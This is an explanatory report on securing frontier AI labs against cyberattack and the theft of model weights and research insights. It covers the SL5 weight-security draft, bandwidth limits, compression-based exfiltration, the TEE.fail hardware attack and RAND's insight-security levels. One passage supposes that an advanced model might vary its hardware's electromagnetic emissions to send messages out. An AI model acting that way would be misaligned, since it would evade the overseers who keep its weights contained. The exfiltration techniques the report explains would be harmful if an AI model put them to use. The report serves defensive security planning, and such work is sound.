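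Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's controls. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI found that the best of these models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber capabilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that a separate comparison by Epoch put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

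GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026. If the gap AISI found between open and closed models persists, anyone will be able to download a model with similar hacking ability by sometime between about March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its comparison does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview. If they do, they may be much cheaper. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and the comparable Claude model $12.50 on tasks that both solved every time.

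Defenders with a better model have no head start if they leave known flaws unfixed, because attackers often don't need an equally good model to exploit them. In late November the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks, none of which exploited new kinds of weakness. The attackers were combining publicly available hacking software with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

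Finding flaws is now the fast part of securing software. In November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the project behind Linux, the operating system that runs most data centres, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation overall, which fits Brockman's view that defenders could act first. But a fix protects a machine only after someone installs it.

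### The PHP emergency

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run commands on a web server. Defenders had a head start in this case, which makes it a useful test of how much a head start helps.

In 2024, researchers found several bugs that had been in PHP for more than a decade, but nobody could turn them into an attack, so the maintainers left them unfixed. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Calif used AI to help build working attacks in 2026. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that a small group of maintainers had long known of the problem. The maintainers' decision to wait depended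 on how skilled attackers were in 2024, and AI made that decision out of date without any change to the code.

Calif reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, and months of confidential work followed. The largest hosting companies received fixes before the public did, so that attackers could not study the changes while most websites were still exposed. The secret largely held, but Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the public release. At least one attacker had therefore either learned the details or found the flaws independently.

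Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that widespread attacks began soon after the release and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), their operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites.

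The feared mass break-ins did not happen, and by December Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. Whittaker attributes much of this outcome to the confidential release and some to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Both explanations suggest that the head start helped, but protecting the large hosts took months of preparation, and many smaller servers were still vulnerable at the end of October.

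### Organisations that cannot keep up

PHP's maintainers are unusually exposed to this problem. Whittaker notes that they receive more and more bug reports, while the number of contributors has stayed about the same. AI helps strangers find bugs more than it helps a few overworked people judge which reports are real, write fixes and check that they break nothing. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wider, exponential rise in reported vulnerabilities that will take a long time to level off. The strain on emergency responders may be a sign that the system is working, as Lambert believes, but it also means they have little capacity left for a worse month.

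Dave Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, argues that AI will help attackers more than defenders for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that he began with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical, while defenders' problems are political. An attacker can let an AI agent act freely and lose little if it fails. A defender's agent could shut down a service that people depend on, so several teams may have to approve what it does. In line with this constraint, Brockman advises companies to start with read-only agents while a person makes every decision.

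*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, first published in 2025, includes a survey of AI and security specialists. Their prevailing view was likewise that AI would keep benefiting attackers more than defenders, but that the gap would narrow over time. The survey predates Zero Energy and the record patching of 2026, so it is better evidence of the reasons for concern than of the current balance between attackers and defenders.

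Low spending is another obstacle for defenders. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that can uncover old weaknesses. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations that progress in AI had changed their risks.

A leading AI lab can afford good security staff, but it can't build everything itself. It relies on open-source software maintained by small teams, equipment from many manufacturers, and ordinary businesses with access to its offices or accounts. If a supplier takes three months to fix a flaw, the lab is exposed for that long unless it can isolate the affected system or do without it. The lab can use its own model to find flaws in a supplier's product and write the fixes, but the supplier still has to accept, test and distribute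 them.

### What a takeoff would change

A takeoff would probably make attackers wait longer for a model equal to the leading lab's, especially if the lab stopped releasing models for others to learn from. Even if open models remained four months behind, an attacker using them on the last day of a six-month takeoff would have a model comparable to the one the lab had at the end of the second month. With a seven-month gap, the attacker's model would be comparable to one the lab had before the takeoff began.

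A thief could erase that advantage by copying the newest weights and running them, so protecting the weights is part of the lab's cyber defence. A rival state could also erase it if it had a strong unreleased model or was going through its own takeoff. The lab could not safely judge either attacker's ability from the models available to download.

Everyone would find flaws faster, but the lab would have the better model and complete access to its own code. However, it would also be producing new code so fast that a review finished in the first month would not cover most of the software running in the third. The lab would have to search continuously. It would also have to recheck old bugs with each new model, because a bug that one model could not exploit might be easy for the next. The PHP maintainers' judgement took two years to go out of date. At ten times the pace of progress, a similar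 change would take about ten weeks.

Installing fixes would speed up least. A lab could automate most repairs to its own software, although it might hesitate to restart machines during a valuable training run. Suppliers would still need time to test changes, and some equipment faults would require new parts. If fixing a serious flaw took as long to coordinate as it did for PHP2Shell, the work could take up much of the takeoff. The head start is therefore most useful for fixing known flaws and removing unnecessary software before the six months begin.

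### When the encryption itself might fail

A mathematical discovery about cryptography could weaken thousands of products at once. Most flaws affect one product, and its maker can release a fix, but in this case there would be no faulty code to correct. Labs use cryptography to protect stored weights and the links between data centres, and to check that software updates are genuine. Much of this depends on public-key cryptography, which lets computers that have never shared a secret agree on a key. Its security relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

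Lattice problems, which concern regular grids of points in many dimensions, are the basis of several newer cryptographic systems meant to resist quantum computers. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems with results by an internal Claude model. Three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The fourth gives a new attack, a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger. A computer has checked the proofs, as The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

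In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for agreeing on keys and for digital signatures. The panel expects the attack to improve, but advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. The US standards agency NIST said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. A lab that has adopted these standards therefore has no reason to go back to older methods, which a large enough quantum computer would break.

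Other discoveries remain secret. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography now in use. That week, officials urged a faster switch to newer systems, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's NCSC said these findings were separate from the lattice papers, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

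Secrecy gives defenders time to replace the weak systems, but only until someone else makes the same discovery. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made this point in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), which argues for careful disclosure and against slowing the research. Nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs, especially since someone could steal the model and have it look for the same weaknesses.

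Replacing encryption is also slower than installing an ordinary update, since both ends of a connection have to support the new method and some equipment has the old one built in. An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and keep it until a way to read it appears. In a takeoff, that wait might be months instead of decades, and the lab could not get the recordings back. Combining a lattice-based method with an older one helps, because an attacker then has to break both. For its most valuable files, a lab also needs protections that would still work if the encryption failed.

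## Keeping model weights from being stolen

During a takeoff, a thief who copied the leading lab's newest model weights would have the lab's AI research workforce without having to train anything. The thief could run as many copies as the available chips allowed, though how much that limit matters depends on what the copies are used for.

### What a thief would gain

Research takes the most chips. In the simple model of the software feedback loop, research output is proportional to the number of AI researchers. A thief with a tenth of the lab's computing power would therefore take ten months to achieve a doubling of software that takes the lab one month. After a single theft, the thief would start level with the lab but then fall behind. The model exaggerates this handicap, because large workforces are less efficient, so a tenth of the researchers would produce more than a tenth of the results.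 The handicap is also smaller for a state with large data centres of its own.

Hacking takes far fewer chips than AI research. Given how little GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's test network cost, even a small cluster could run a stolen model against many targets. The developer's safeguards would not stop a thief for long. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on the views of more than 20 experts, cites research showing that a thief can remove such safeguards with relatively few fine-tuning examples and keep the model's full abilities. A shortage of chips would therefore do more to preserve the lab's research lead than to prevent misuse.

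### A network with no way in

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give a detailed design for preventing the theft of model weights. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose working groups include security engineers from the leading labs. The standard is a preliminary draft (version 0.1) and covers only the protections that take longest to prepare.

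The draft assumes an OC5 attacker. Its main use case is a lab close to fully automating AI research, when a model's value comes increasingly from the research it does inside the company. Each lab decides which models are capable enough to need this protection. The draft also covers research, software, and the data going into and out of the models, but its strictest rules are for weights. Weights suit strict rules because a lab can keep them on a few secured servers, as RAND notes in its work on algorithmic insights.

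The outermost layer is an air-gapped network on which the lab develops, trains and runs its protected models. It has no connection to the internet or any other outside system, so breaking into the company's email doesn't give an attacker access to it. Offices and data centres in different cities can join the network if every room with access to it meets the same physical requirements. The lab still has to bring in software, hardware and training data, and it has to screen them.

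The weight enclaves are inside this network and contain only the systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those that train, run or fine-tune the model or examine its internal workings. Each enclave occupies a single building. A lab can have several enclaves, but it is not allowed to connect them directly by network.

The experiments that AI researchers design run outside the enclaves, on confined machines with few privileges. This separation makes the setup workable for automated research, because AI agents can keep writing and running untested code as long as none of it runs on the machines that hold the weights.

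Inside an enclave, no program runs without approval. The lab tests each program and adds a cryptographic signature, and the AI chips check the signature before running it. Nobody can open an interactive coding session there, so a researcher who wants to try a new way of examining the model has to finish the code, submit it and wait. That delay could be a serious problem in a takeoff.

Signing also would not stop an attacker who controls the host computer from running approved operations in an order that leaks data, even though each operation is harmless by itself. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and acknowledge that current chips have no mechanism to prevent it. They suggest having the chip check the order of operations, or merging operations into larger blocks that the lab has verified as a whole. The draft leaves open whether either method would work for ordinary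 training and research.

Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers. If one device has a flaw or a hidden backdoor, the other still protects the data. The draft takes this "Rule of Two" from the US National Security Agency. The rule doesn't require the devices to use different encryption methods, but a lab worried about new discoveries in cryptography would want that as well.

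### Shielded rooms and two-person rules

The physical requirements come largely from US rules for rooms where intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that blocks sound and radio signals. The rooms have no windows unless safety codes require them, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from following an authorised person inside.

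Computers give off faint electromagnetic signals, from which a well-equipped intelligence agency can reconstruct some of what the machines are processing. The draft requires a second layer of shielding around the racks that process protected models, which must weaken these signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out. Special conditioning of the power supply blocks signals that could escape through the electricity lines. Network cables leaving the secure area run through hardened pipes with alarms, even when the traffic is encrypted.

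These measures don't stop an authorised employee from copying the weights to a storage drive. The draft therefore requires two authorised people to be present at all times in secure areas, and two people to approve critical operations on the weights. A lab can enforce the second rule by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone. The draft also requires a constant escort for anyone without the highest internal clearance.

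Private vetting is weaker than government vetting, and according to the draft, labs may need government help to screen staff well enough for an OC5 attacker. Two-person rules partly compensate, because a state would have to recruit two people with the right access at the same time. The draft also allows a company's own chief security officer to certify its buildings, but leaves open whether self-certification offers meaningful assurance. A company in a race would have an incentive to approve its own work.

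### How slow the exit has to be

If all these layers fail and an attacker controls every machine in an enclave, the last protection is an outbound bandwidth limit, enforced in hardware, on how much data can leave the enclave each second. The attacker can't remove this limit by changing software, and because the weights are very large, it slows their theft.

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt (2024) proposed limiting how much data can leave the servers that answer customers. These limits are relatively simple to enforce. Even a limit too loose to stop theft would force the attacker to take over a substantial share of the outgoing traffic, which a lab is more likely to notice.

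The limit on outbound data must be lower than the model's size divided by the time the lab wants to protect it. A 2-terabyte model would leak in 180 days, or about 15.6 million seconds, at about 129 kilobytes a second. Plain text takes about four bytes per token, the word fragment in which language models read and write, so that rate would carry about 32,000 tokens a second.

A thief would compress the weights first. Companies already compress their models by a factor of about two to four to run them more cheaply, but the compressed models must still answer quickly. A thief can use much harsher methods and repair the damage later. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested one such method in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They split the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of patterns. They then did the same with the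 remaining errors, for up to four rounds. To restore the model, they trained it briefly on ordinary text.

On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this reduced storage to 1.15 bits per parameter and lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by only 1.6%. The repair used about a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the original training data. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though going from the usual 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. They also suggest that much larger models could be compressed 100-fold or more. They base that estimate on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, rather than on a test of whether the restored model still worked. Their results for a 7-billion-parameter model, with a much shorter repair, were weaker. A defender should still plan for 100-fold compression, because a thief during a takeoff could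 use models comparable to the stolen one to improve the method.

| What the thief has to move | Size | Rate that moves it in 180 days | Plain text at that rate | Time to move it at 129 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full model | 2 terabytes | 129 kilobytes a second | 32,000 tokens a second | 180 days |
| The model compressed 16-fold | 125 gigabytes | 8 kilobytes a second | 2,000 tokens a second | 11 days |
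| The model compressed 100-fold | 20 gigabytes | 1.3 kilobytes a second | 320 tokens a second | 43 hours |
| A model a tenth the size, compressed 100-fold | 2 gigabytes | 0.13 kilobytes a second | 32 tokens a second | 4 hours |

Compression also gives the lab less time to catch the thief. If the lab has a 1% chance of detecting the leak on any given day, a thief who needs 180 days escapes detection about 16% of the time. A thief who needs 11 days escapes about 89% of the time.

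The limit would also have to fall as models get smaller, and a takeoff may well produce smaller models. Dean expected the largest models to grow until early 2027 and then shrink as automated research made them more efficient. The same efficiency gains would let the lab run more AI researchers, which would have more to send out. The standard assumes that a protected model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and requires other protections if that stops being true, which could happen within months in a fast takeoff.

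If a lab improves a model mainly by fine-tuning, a thief who already has the earlier version might need to steal only the changes to the weights, which could be far smaller than the whole model. A lab that suspects an earlier theft should therefore use the size of the update to set its limit on how much data can leave the network.

The defender can use compression too, because text compresses much better than weights. A language model can predict the likely next token, so the sender needs to send only the corrections to its predictions. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) reduced real chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their tokenised size without losing anything. A token then takes less than two bits instead of four bytes, so under the limit of 1.3 kilobytes a second, the lab could send more than 5,000 tokens a second instead of 320. However,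 both ends have to run the same model and get exactly the same predictions, and small numerical differences between machines can make the message unreadable.

Rinberg and colleagues also tested a much stricter arrangement, in which a powerful model can answer only yes or no. A weaker model outside the enclave attempts a problem, asks the powerful model ten questions about its attempt, and revises it. Among problems that a stronger model could solve, the ten one-bit answers let the weaker model correct 23% to 72% of its mistakes on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones.

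These figures make the method look better than it is. When the weaker model answered its own questions, it did nearly as well on many tests and better on one set of competition mathematics problems. The stronger model was also given the correct answers, which it would not have in real research. So labs should not yet count on running a research programme through yes-or-no answers.

### Serving customers or only the lab

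A limit on outgoing data also limits how many customers a model can serve, because its answers have to leave the building. Brown and colleagues estimate that a typical text-only user might receive ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. At that rate, a limit of 129 kilobytes a second would allow about 370,000 users. Guarding against 100-fold compression of the weights would reduce that to about 3,700. A one-megabyte image uses as much capacity as about a month of text for one user.

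A thief can also hide stolen weights in customer traffic. Brown and colleagues model an attack in which the thief has already taken over the server and opens fake customer accounts. The server then hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers to those accounts. Inspecting the traffic may not reveal the theft, because each answer is in the expected format.

A model used only inside the lab has no such accounts. Under the SL5 design, it cannot serve the public because the protected network has no outside connection. Data that leaks from an enclave reaches another closed network, and the thief has to get it out of that network too.

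The lab's own AI researchers could still use up the limit quickly. If 100,000 copies shared 32,000 tokens a second, each could send about one token every three seconds. At 320 tokens a second, each could send about one every five minutes. Most of their thinking would have to stay in the enclave. The draft suggests that the lab could strip out the model's reasoning before sending its answers, combine results, or send only the plan for an experiment and let a less capable model outside write the code. The last option saves the most bandwidth, but a weaker model would then do part of the lab's research.

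Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the limit. The right limit depends on how small a thief could make the model and how much the lab's researchers need to send, and both could change during the takeoff. A lab could allow for this by installing hardware whose limit staff can lower easily but can raise only with two people present.

### Protecting weights while chips use them

A lab can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but ordinary chips have to decrypt them before doing calculations. Confidential computing protects the decrypted weights. The processor sets aside an area of memory isolated from the rest of the machine, so that even the operating system and administrators cannot read it. The processor can also produce a signed record of the software it is running, a process called attestation. The owner of the weights checks this record before sending the key that decrypts them.

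Anthropic has described two ways to extend this protection to AI chips. The chip can have its own isolation built in or rely on a protected area in the computer's main processor. The second is weaker, because an attacker who defeats the main processor may also get at the AI chip. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation and code checking on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the main processor in this way. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to resist.

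That exclusion matters in practice. SecurityWeek reported on TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology put a device between a computer's processor and its memory, watched the traffic and extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected areas. With those keys, an attacker can also defeat the attestation for NVIDIA's AI chips and run work without protection while appearing to be secure. The attack requires physical access, so the shielded rooms and two-person rules in an SL5 building would make it much harder. But a lab that rents machines in someone else's data centre has to trust the people who work there.

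NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin system protects more of the machine. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single protected area that spans 72 AI chips, 36 main processors and the links between them, with up to 98% of the speed of an unprotected system. This helps because leading models are too big for one chip and have to send data between many. But the protected area still includes the main processors, so a lab has to trust those too. With Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, a lab doesn't have to trust the main processor, which is closer to what SL5 requires.

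Models are less well protected during training than in use. Gekker and colleagues find that most work on confidential computing concerns models answering questions, although training systems hold data, designs and partly trained models that are just as sensitive. This gap would be serious for a lab in a takeoff, because its most valuable model would often still be in training.

*AI Security Priorities* also proposes a secure weight module, a sealed device that would store a model's weights and do all the calculations involving them. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions, so an attacker would have far fewer parts to exploit. Fixed circuits would keep the memory for weights separate from the memory for questions and answers. A separate monitor would watch for invalid operations, and the device could erase its secrets if someone tried to open it.

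Banks already use sealed devices to protect cryptographic keys, but those perform simple operations, and a sealed module for AI would have to contain the equivalent of a full AI chip. A complete module is probably several years from use. The proposed chip would also run only finished models, with weights that the lab could write just once. That suits a model that stays the same for a year, but during a takeoff a lab would retrain its models constantly and would still need enclaves for that work.

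### The cost of keeping training in one building

The single-building rule could slow research more than any other part of the design. When a lab trains a model on many chips, each chip works out how the weights should change, and the chips then combine these changes, called gradients. A full set of gradients is about as large as the model, and in conventional training the chips exchange them after every step, often within seconds.

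Enclaves at different sites cannot exchange gradients directly, because no direct network may connect them. Even if the lab sent the gradients out within the bandwidth limit, a single 2-terabyte exchange would take 180 days. The draft proposes carrying encrypted drives between buildings instead. With one delivery a day, the sites could combine their work only about 180 times during the takeoff.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that reinforcement learning might tolerate one exchange between sites a day. Much of its computing goes into generating attempts at a problem, which each site could do separately. They acknowledge that training across sites may otherwise be infeasible. If so, a lab with its chips spread evenly over four sites could use only a quarter of them for its largest training run.

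Running a finished model is easier to spread across sites. Couriers could take a copy to an enclave at each of the four sites, which could then all host AI researchers. But each delivery puts the complete weights on portable drives, so their size no longer protects them. The lab would then rely on encryption, the couriers and the people who hold the keys.

The rule could be relaxed if encrypted long-distance links proved safe against the most capable states, but the draft leaves open whether they are. A country that builds its data centres close together would have less need of such links. In Dean's scenario, China reaches the highest level of weight security a few months before the United States in late 2027, partly because China has concentrated its AI work in one zone.

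### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation bypasses these protections because it needs only a model's answers. Bandwidth limits do little to prevent it, since the answers are much smaller than the weights. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each take up about 4 gigabytes, which could be sent out in less than nine hours at 129 kilobytes a second. Even under the limit for 100-fold compression, sending them would take only about five weeks.

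Someone who copies a model by training another on its answers gets less than someone who steals its weights. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models usually perform significantly worse than the originals, though the studies they cite are from 2023 and 2024. The copier also needs enough chips to train a model as well as run it. But a state that already has a fairly strong model needs only to close the gap with the stronger one, and it can choose questions about whatever its own model does badly.

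A lab can hinder distillation, the training of another model on its model's answers, by hiding the model's reasoning, withholding the probabilities behind each word, adding noise or blocking accounts with suspicious patterns of questions. Some of these measures also make the answers less useful to honest customers. Gekker and colleagues consider distillation an open problem for many uses of AI, and one that limits the protection even a perfect secure weight module can provide. Cryptographers spent decades working out which operations a sealed device can safely perform with a secret key, but nobody has comparable results for a device that answers questions with a secret model.

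If a lab keeps its newest model internal, customers can't copy it. But the code and reports that AI researchers pass to one another would still make excellent training data for a rival. Most of that material would sit outside the enclaves, where more people and programs could reach it.

### What labs say and what outsiders think

The leading labs broadly agree on the kind of protection they need. Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI has called for extending trusted computing to AI chips, that Anthropic has co-published its design for confidential computing, and that Google DeepMind's safety framework includes confidential computing for its highest-risk models. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer also contributed to the SL5 draft, though their being acknowledged does not imply that they endorse all of it. These positions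 show what the labs want to build, but they are poor evidence of the defenses an attacker would face today.

Outside assessments have been less reassuring. In April 2025, Dean placed OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 for weight security and thought Google might be at level 3. Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees at a leading company could interact with the weights in their daily work, which made insiders the main weakness. The assessment relied on assumptions about each company's internal controls, and labs may have improved a good deal since. But in 2026 the SL5 Task Force, which works closely with the labs' security staff, was still aiming for the industry to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

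Without government help, a lab that believed it had reached SL5 would have no good way to check. Gekker and colleagues find that labs can hire teams to imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, but that no commercial service can fully simulate an OC5 operation. Several of these researchers work for Irregular, which sells such tests, so they have a commercial interest in calling for more. The group also recommends tests run by governments, which could use intelligence about how states attack.

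## Keeping research methods secret

Bandwidth limits slow the theft of weights but do almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights. Dean counts a defence as broken once a thief takes more than 1 kilobyte of a lab's 10 most important kilobytes of research from the past month. A 2-terabyte model is two billion times larger than that 1 kilobyte. At a limit of 0.13 kilobytes a second, stealing a small, heavily compressed model would take 180 days, but stealing a kilobyte of notes would take about eight seconds. An employee could also read the notes aloud over the phone in about a minute.

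### Why ideas leak

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's guide to this problem (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines insights to include new architectures, better ways to clean training data, methods for improving a model after training, and tricks that let the finished model run on fewer chips. Knowing which ideas failed is also useful to a rival, who can skip those experiments.

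The same insight usually exists in several places. A thief might get a training recipe from the lab's code, an internal document or someone who helped develop it. A lab can keep weights off its employees' laptops, but it has to share ideas with the people who need them for their work.

A valuable insight can be easy to steal. Experts at RAND's workshop thought an idea as simple as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Other insights become visible when a product comes out. For example, competitors could easily see that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were a good idea. But outsiders may not be able to detect a subtle improvement to training.

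A thief can run stolen weights immediately, but needs chips, data and good engineers to use a stolen insight. However, the insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made language models much better at following instructions. Anyone who had stolen it before publication could have improved each new generation of their own models. The most dangerous thief is therefore a rival already close to the frontier, which would have the chips, data and engineers. If that rival had also stolen a capable model, the model could do much of the engineering.

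### Forty-four ways to steal an insight

RAND's study draws on 20 experts, half of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and half of whom contributed remotely. The researchers also interviewed eight experts. Participants judged whether each class of attacker could use each method, and whether particular defences would stop it. The researchers converted these yes-or-no answers to a five-point scale and looked for levels where the defences were too weak or stricter than necessary. The group included experts in security engineering, hardware and espionage, but only one participant's listed expertise was AI research. Its judgements about how spies work are therefore probably more reliable than those about how much security would slow a lab down.

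The study lists 44 methods of attack. Of these, 38 come from RAND's earlier work on weights. The six new ones are:

- learning secrets from former employees
- drawing information out of staff in conversation
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding recording devices inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets

The experts rated human methods as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from OC1 amateurs to OC5 states. Many of these methods depend on the defender's mistakes, so they don't require much skill. For example, someone might leave a password in shared code, or a researcher at a conference might answer a friendly stranger's questions without realising which details are secret. Dean thought in 2025 that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to steal important insights from a leading US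 company.

Better-funded attackers can try more often and wait longer. A state can train someone to become a strong job candidate, or build a relationship with an employee over several years. It can also use unusual technology to eavesdrop. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of a vibrating crisp packet. A lab that moves its secret discussions from chat to a meeting room therefore still has to protect the room against eavesdropping.

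### What each level requires

The ISL scale adds protections for insights on top of those a lab already has for weights. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. A lab can choose different levels for weights and insights, such as SL4 and ISL2, if it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights.

| Level | Main additions | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Tools that detect intrusions on computers and networks; private AI systems for internal tests | Very small |
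| ISL2 | Sharing only with teams that need the information; encrypted devices and messages; security training; exit procedures; protection for whistleblowers | Small |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords; no personal devices or removable drives; screening of new staff; monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two-person access to the most sensitive insights; isolated networks; shielded rooms; controls on travel and publications | Large |
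| ISL5 | Staff confined to one compartment; government-style vetting; no remote work; separate suppliers for different compartments; possibly living on site | Security comes before keeping the work going |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many AI companies may already meet the first two levels. ISL3 resembles what defence contractors do. Reaching the two highest levels would change how a lab operates and might require government help, particularly with vetting, which takes a long time to set up.

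The experts disagreed most about the strict measures. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most from the intelligence world thought them essential for defending against states. The two sides largely agreed that strict security would work better, but that it would be expensive and hamper research. They differed over whether a lab's insights were valuable enough to justify it, and a takeoff would make those insights far more valuable.

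An automated lab might find some ISL4 measures easier than an ordinary lab would. For example, the ban on AI coding assistants that send data to outside companies would be a small burden if the lab ran its own model on its own machines. Other measures could cause new problems. At ISL4, a lab gives different people slightly different versions of a secret document so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. AI agents that built on a recipe altered in this way could waste valuable experiments.

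### One training recipe, two teams

Compartmentalisation means dividing secrets so that each person or computer can access only the part they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary lab where one team has found a method for training models with much less computing power than competitors use. Dr Chen, on another team, is deciding which training data to collect next, so she needs to know how the method's efficiency depends on the data.

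Without compartments, one of Chen's colleagues pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. An attacker who breaks into any of those employees' accounts can take it. At ISL1, the lab encrypts and logs its messages, but any employee's account still gives access to every team's research.

At ISL2, Chen has no access to the other team's files. She asks her manager, and the other team sends her a summary of how different data affects the recipe. The summary contains what she needs but not the recipe itself. An attacker who takes over her account gets only the summary.

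The higher levels make this separation harder to get around. At ISL3, each team's compartment has a codeword, and software logs the summary and alerts security staff because the two teams have never exchanged information. At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer. The summary carries a hidden mark that identifies Chen as the recipient, and her computer tracks any document she makes from it. The two teams use separate encryption keys, so an attacker who controls all of her team's servers still can't read the recipe.

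At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. She sends her question through administrators who cannot see the technical details. Two researchers write the summary in a separate secure building, a security officer checks it, and two people hand it over on a removable drive. An attacker who wants both teams' secrets has to break into both buildings or recruit someone in each.

This could be very slow during a takeoff. If research was moving at ten times today's pace, a three-day exchange would take as long as about a month of progress at today's pace. Chen could do other work while she waited, but many advances come from combining ideas across fields, so the lab would have to choose boundaries that its researchers rarely need to cross. For instance, it might separate the design of new models from the methods for running them cheaply, and keep data selection with the team that trains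 the models.

### A recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device in a conference room. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the criminal complaint alleges that an OpenAI engineer wrapped the device in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. The engineer had no permission to use the room. The room had no camera, but footage from elsewhere in the office showed the engineer near the room about six times in September. OpenAI then installed a camera, which filmed the engineer checking behind the television.

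Federal agents arrested the engineer on 9 October, and OpenAI fired the engineer. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) gives the charge as using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications. The complaint does not explain what the engineer wanted to do with any recordings.

CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that prosecutors also allege that the engineer was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for the engineer's wife and baby.

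The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November to a charge that carries up to five years in prison. The defence says the alleged conduct is out of character (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). It also says that the military official is the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on Wall Street Journal coverage.

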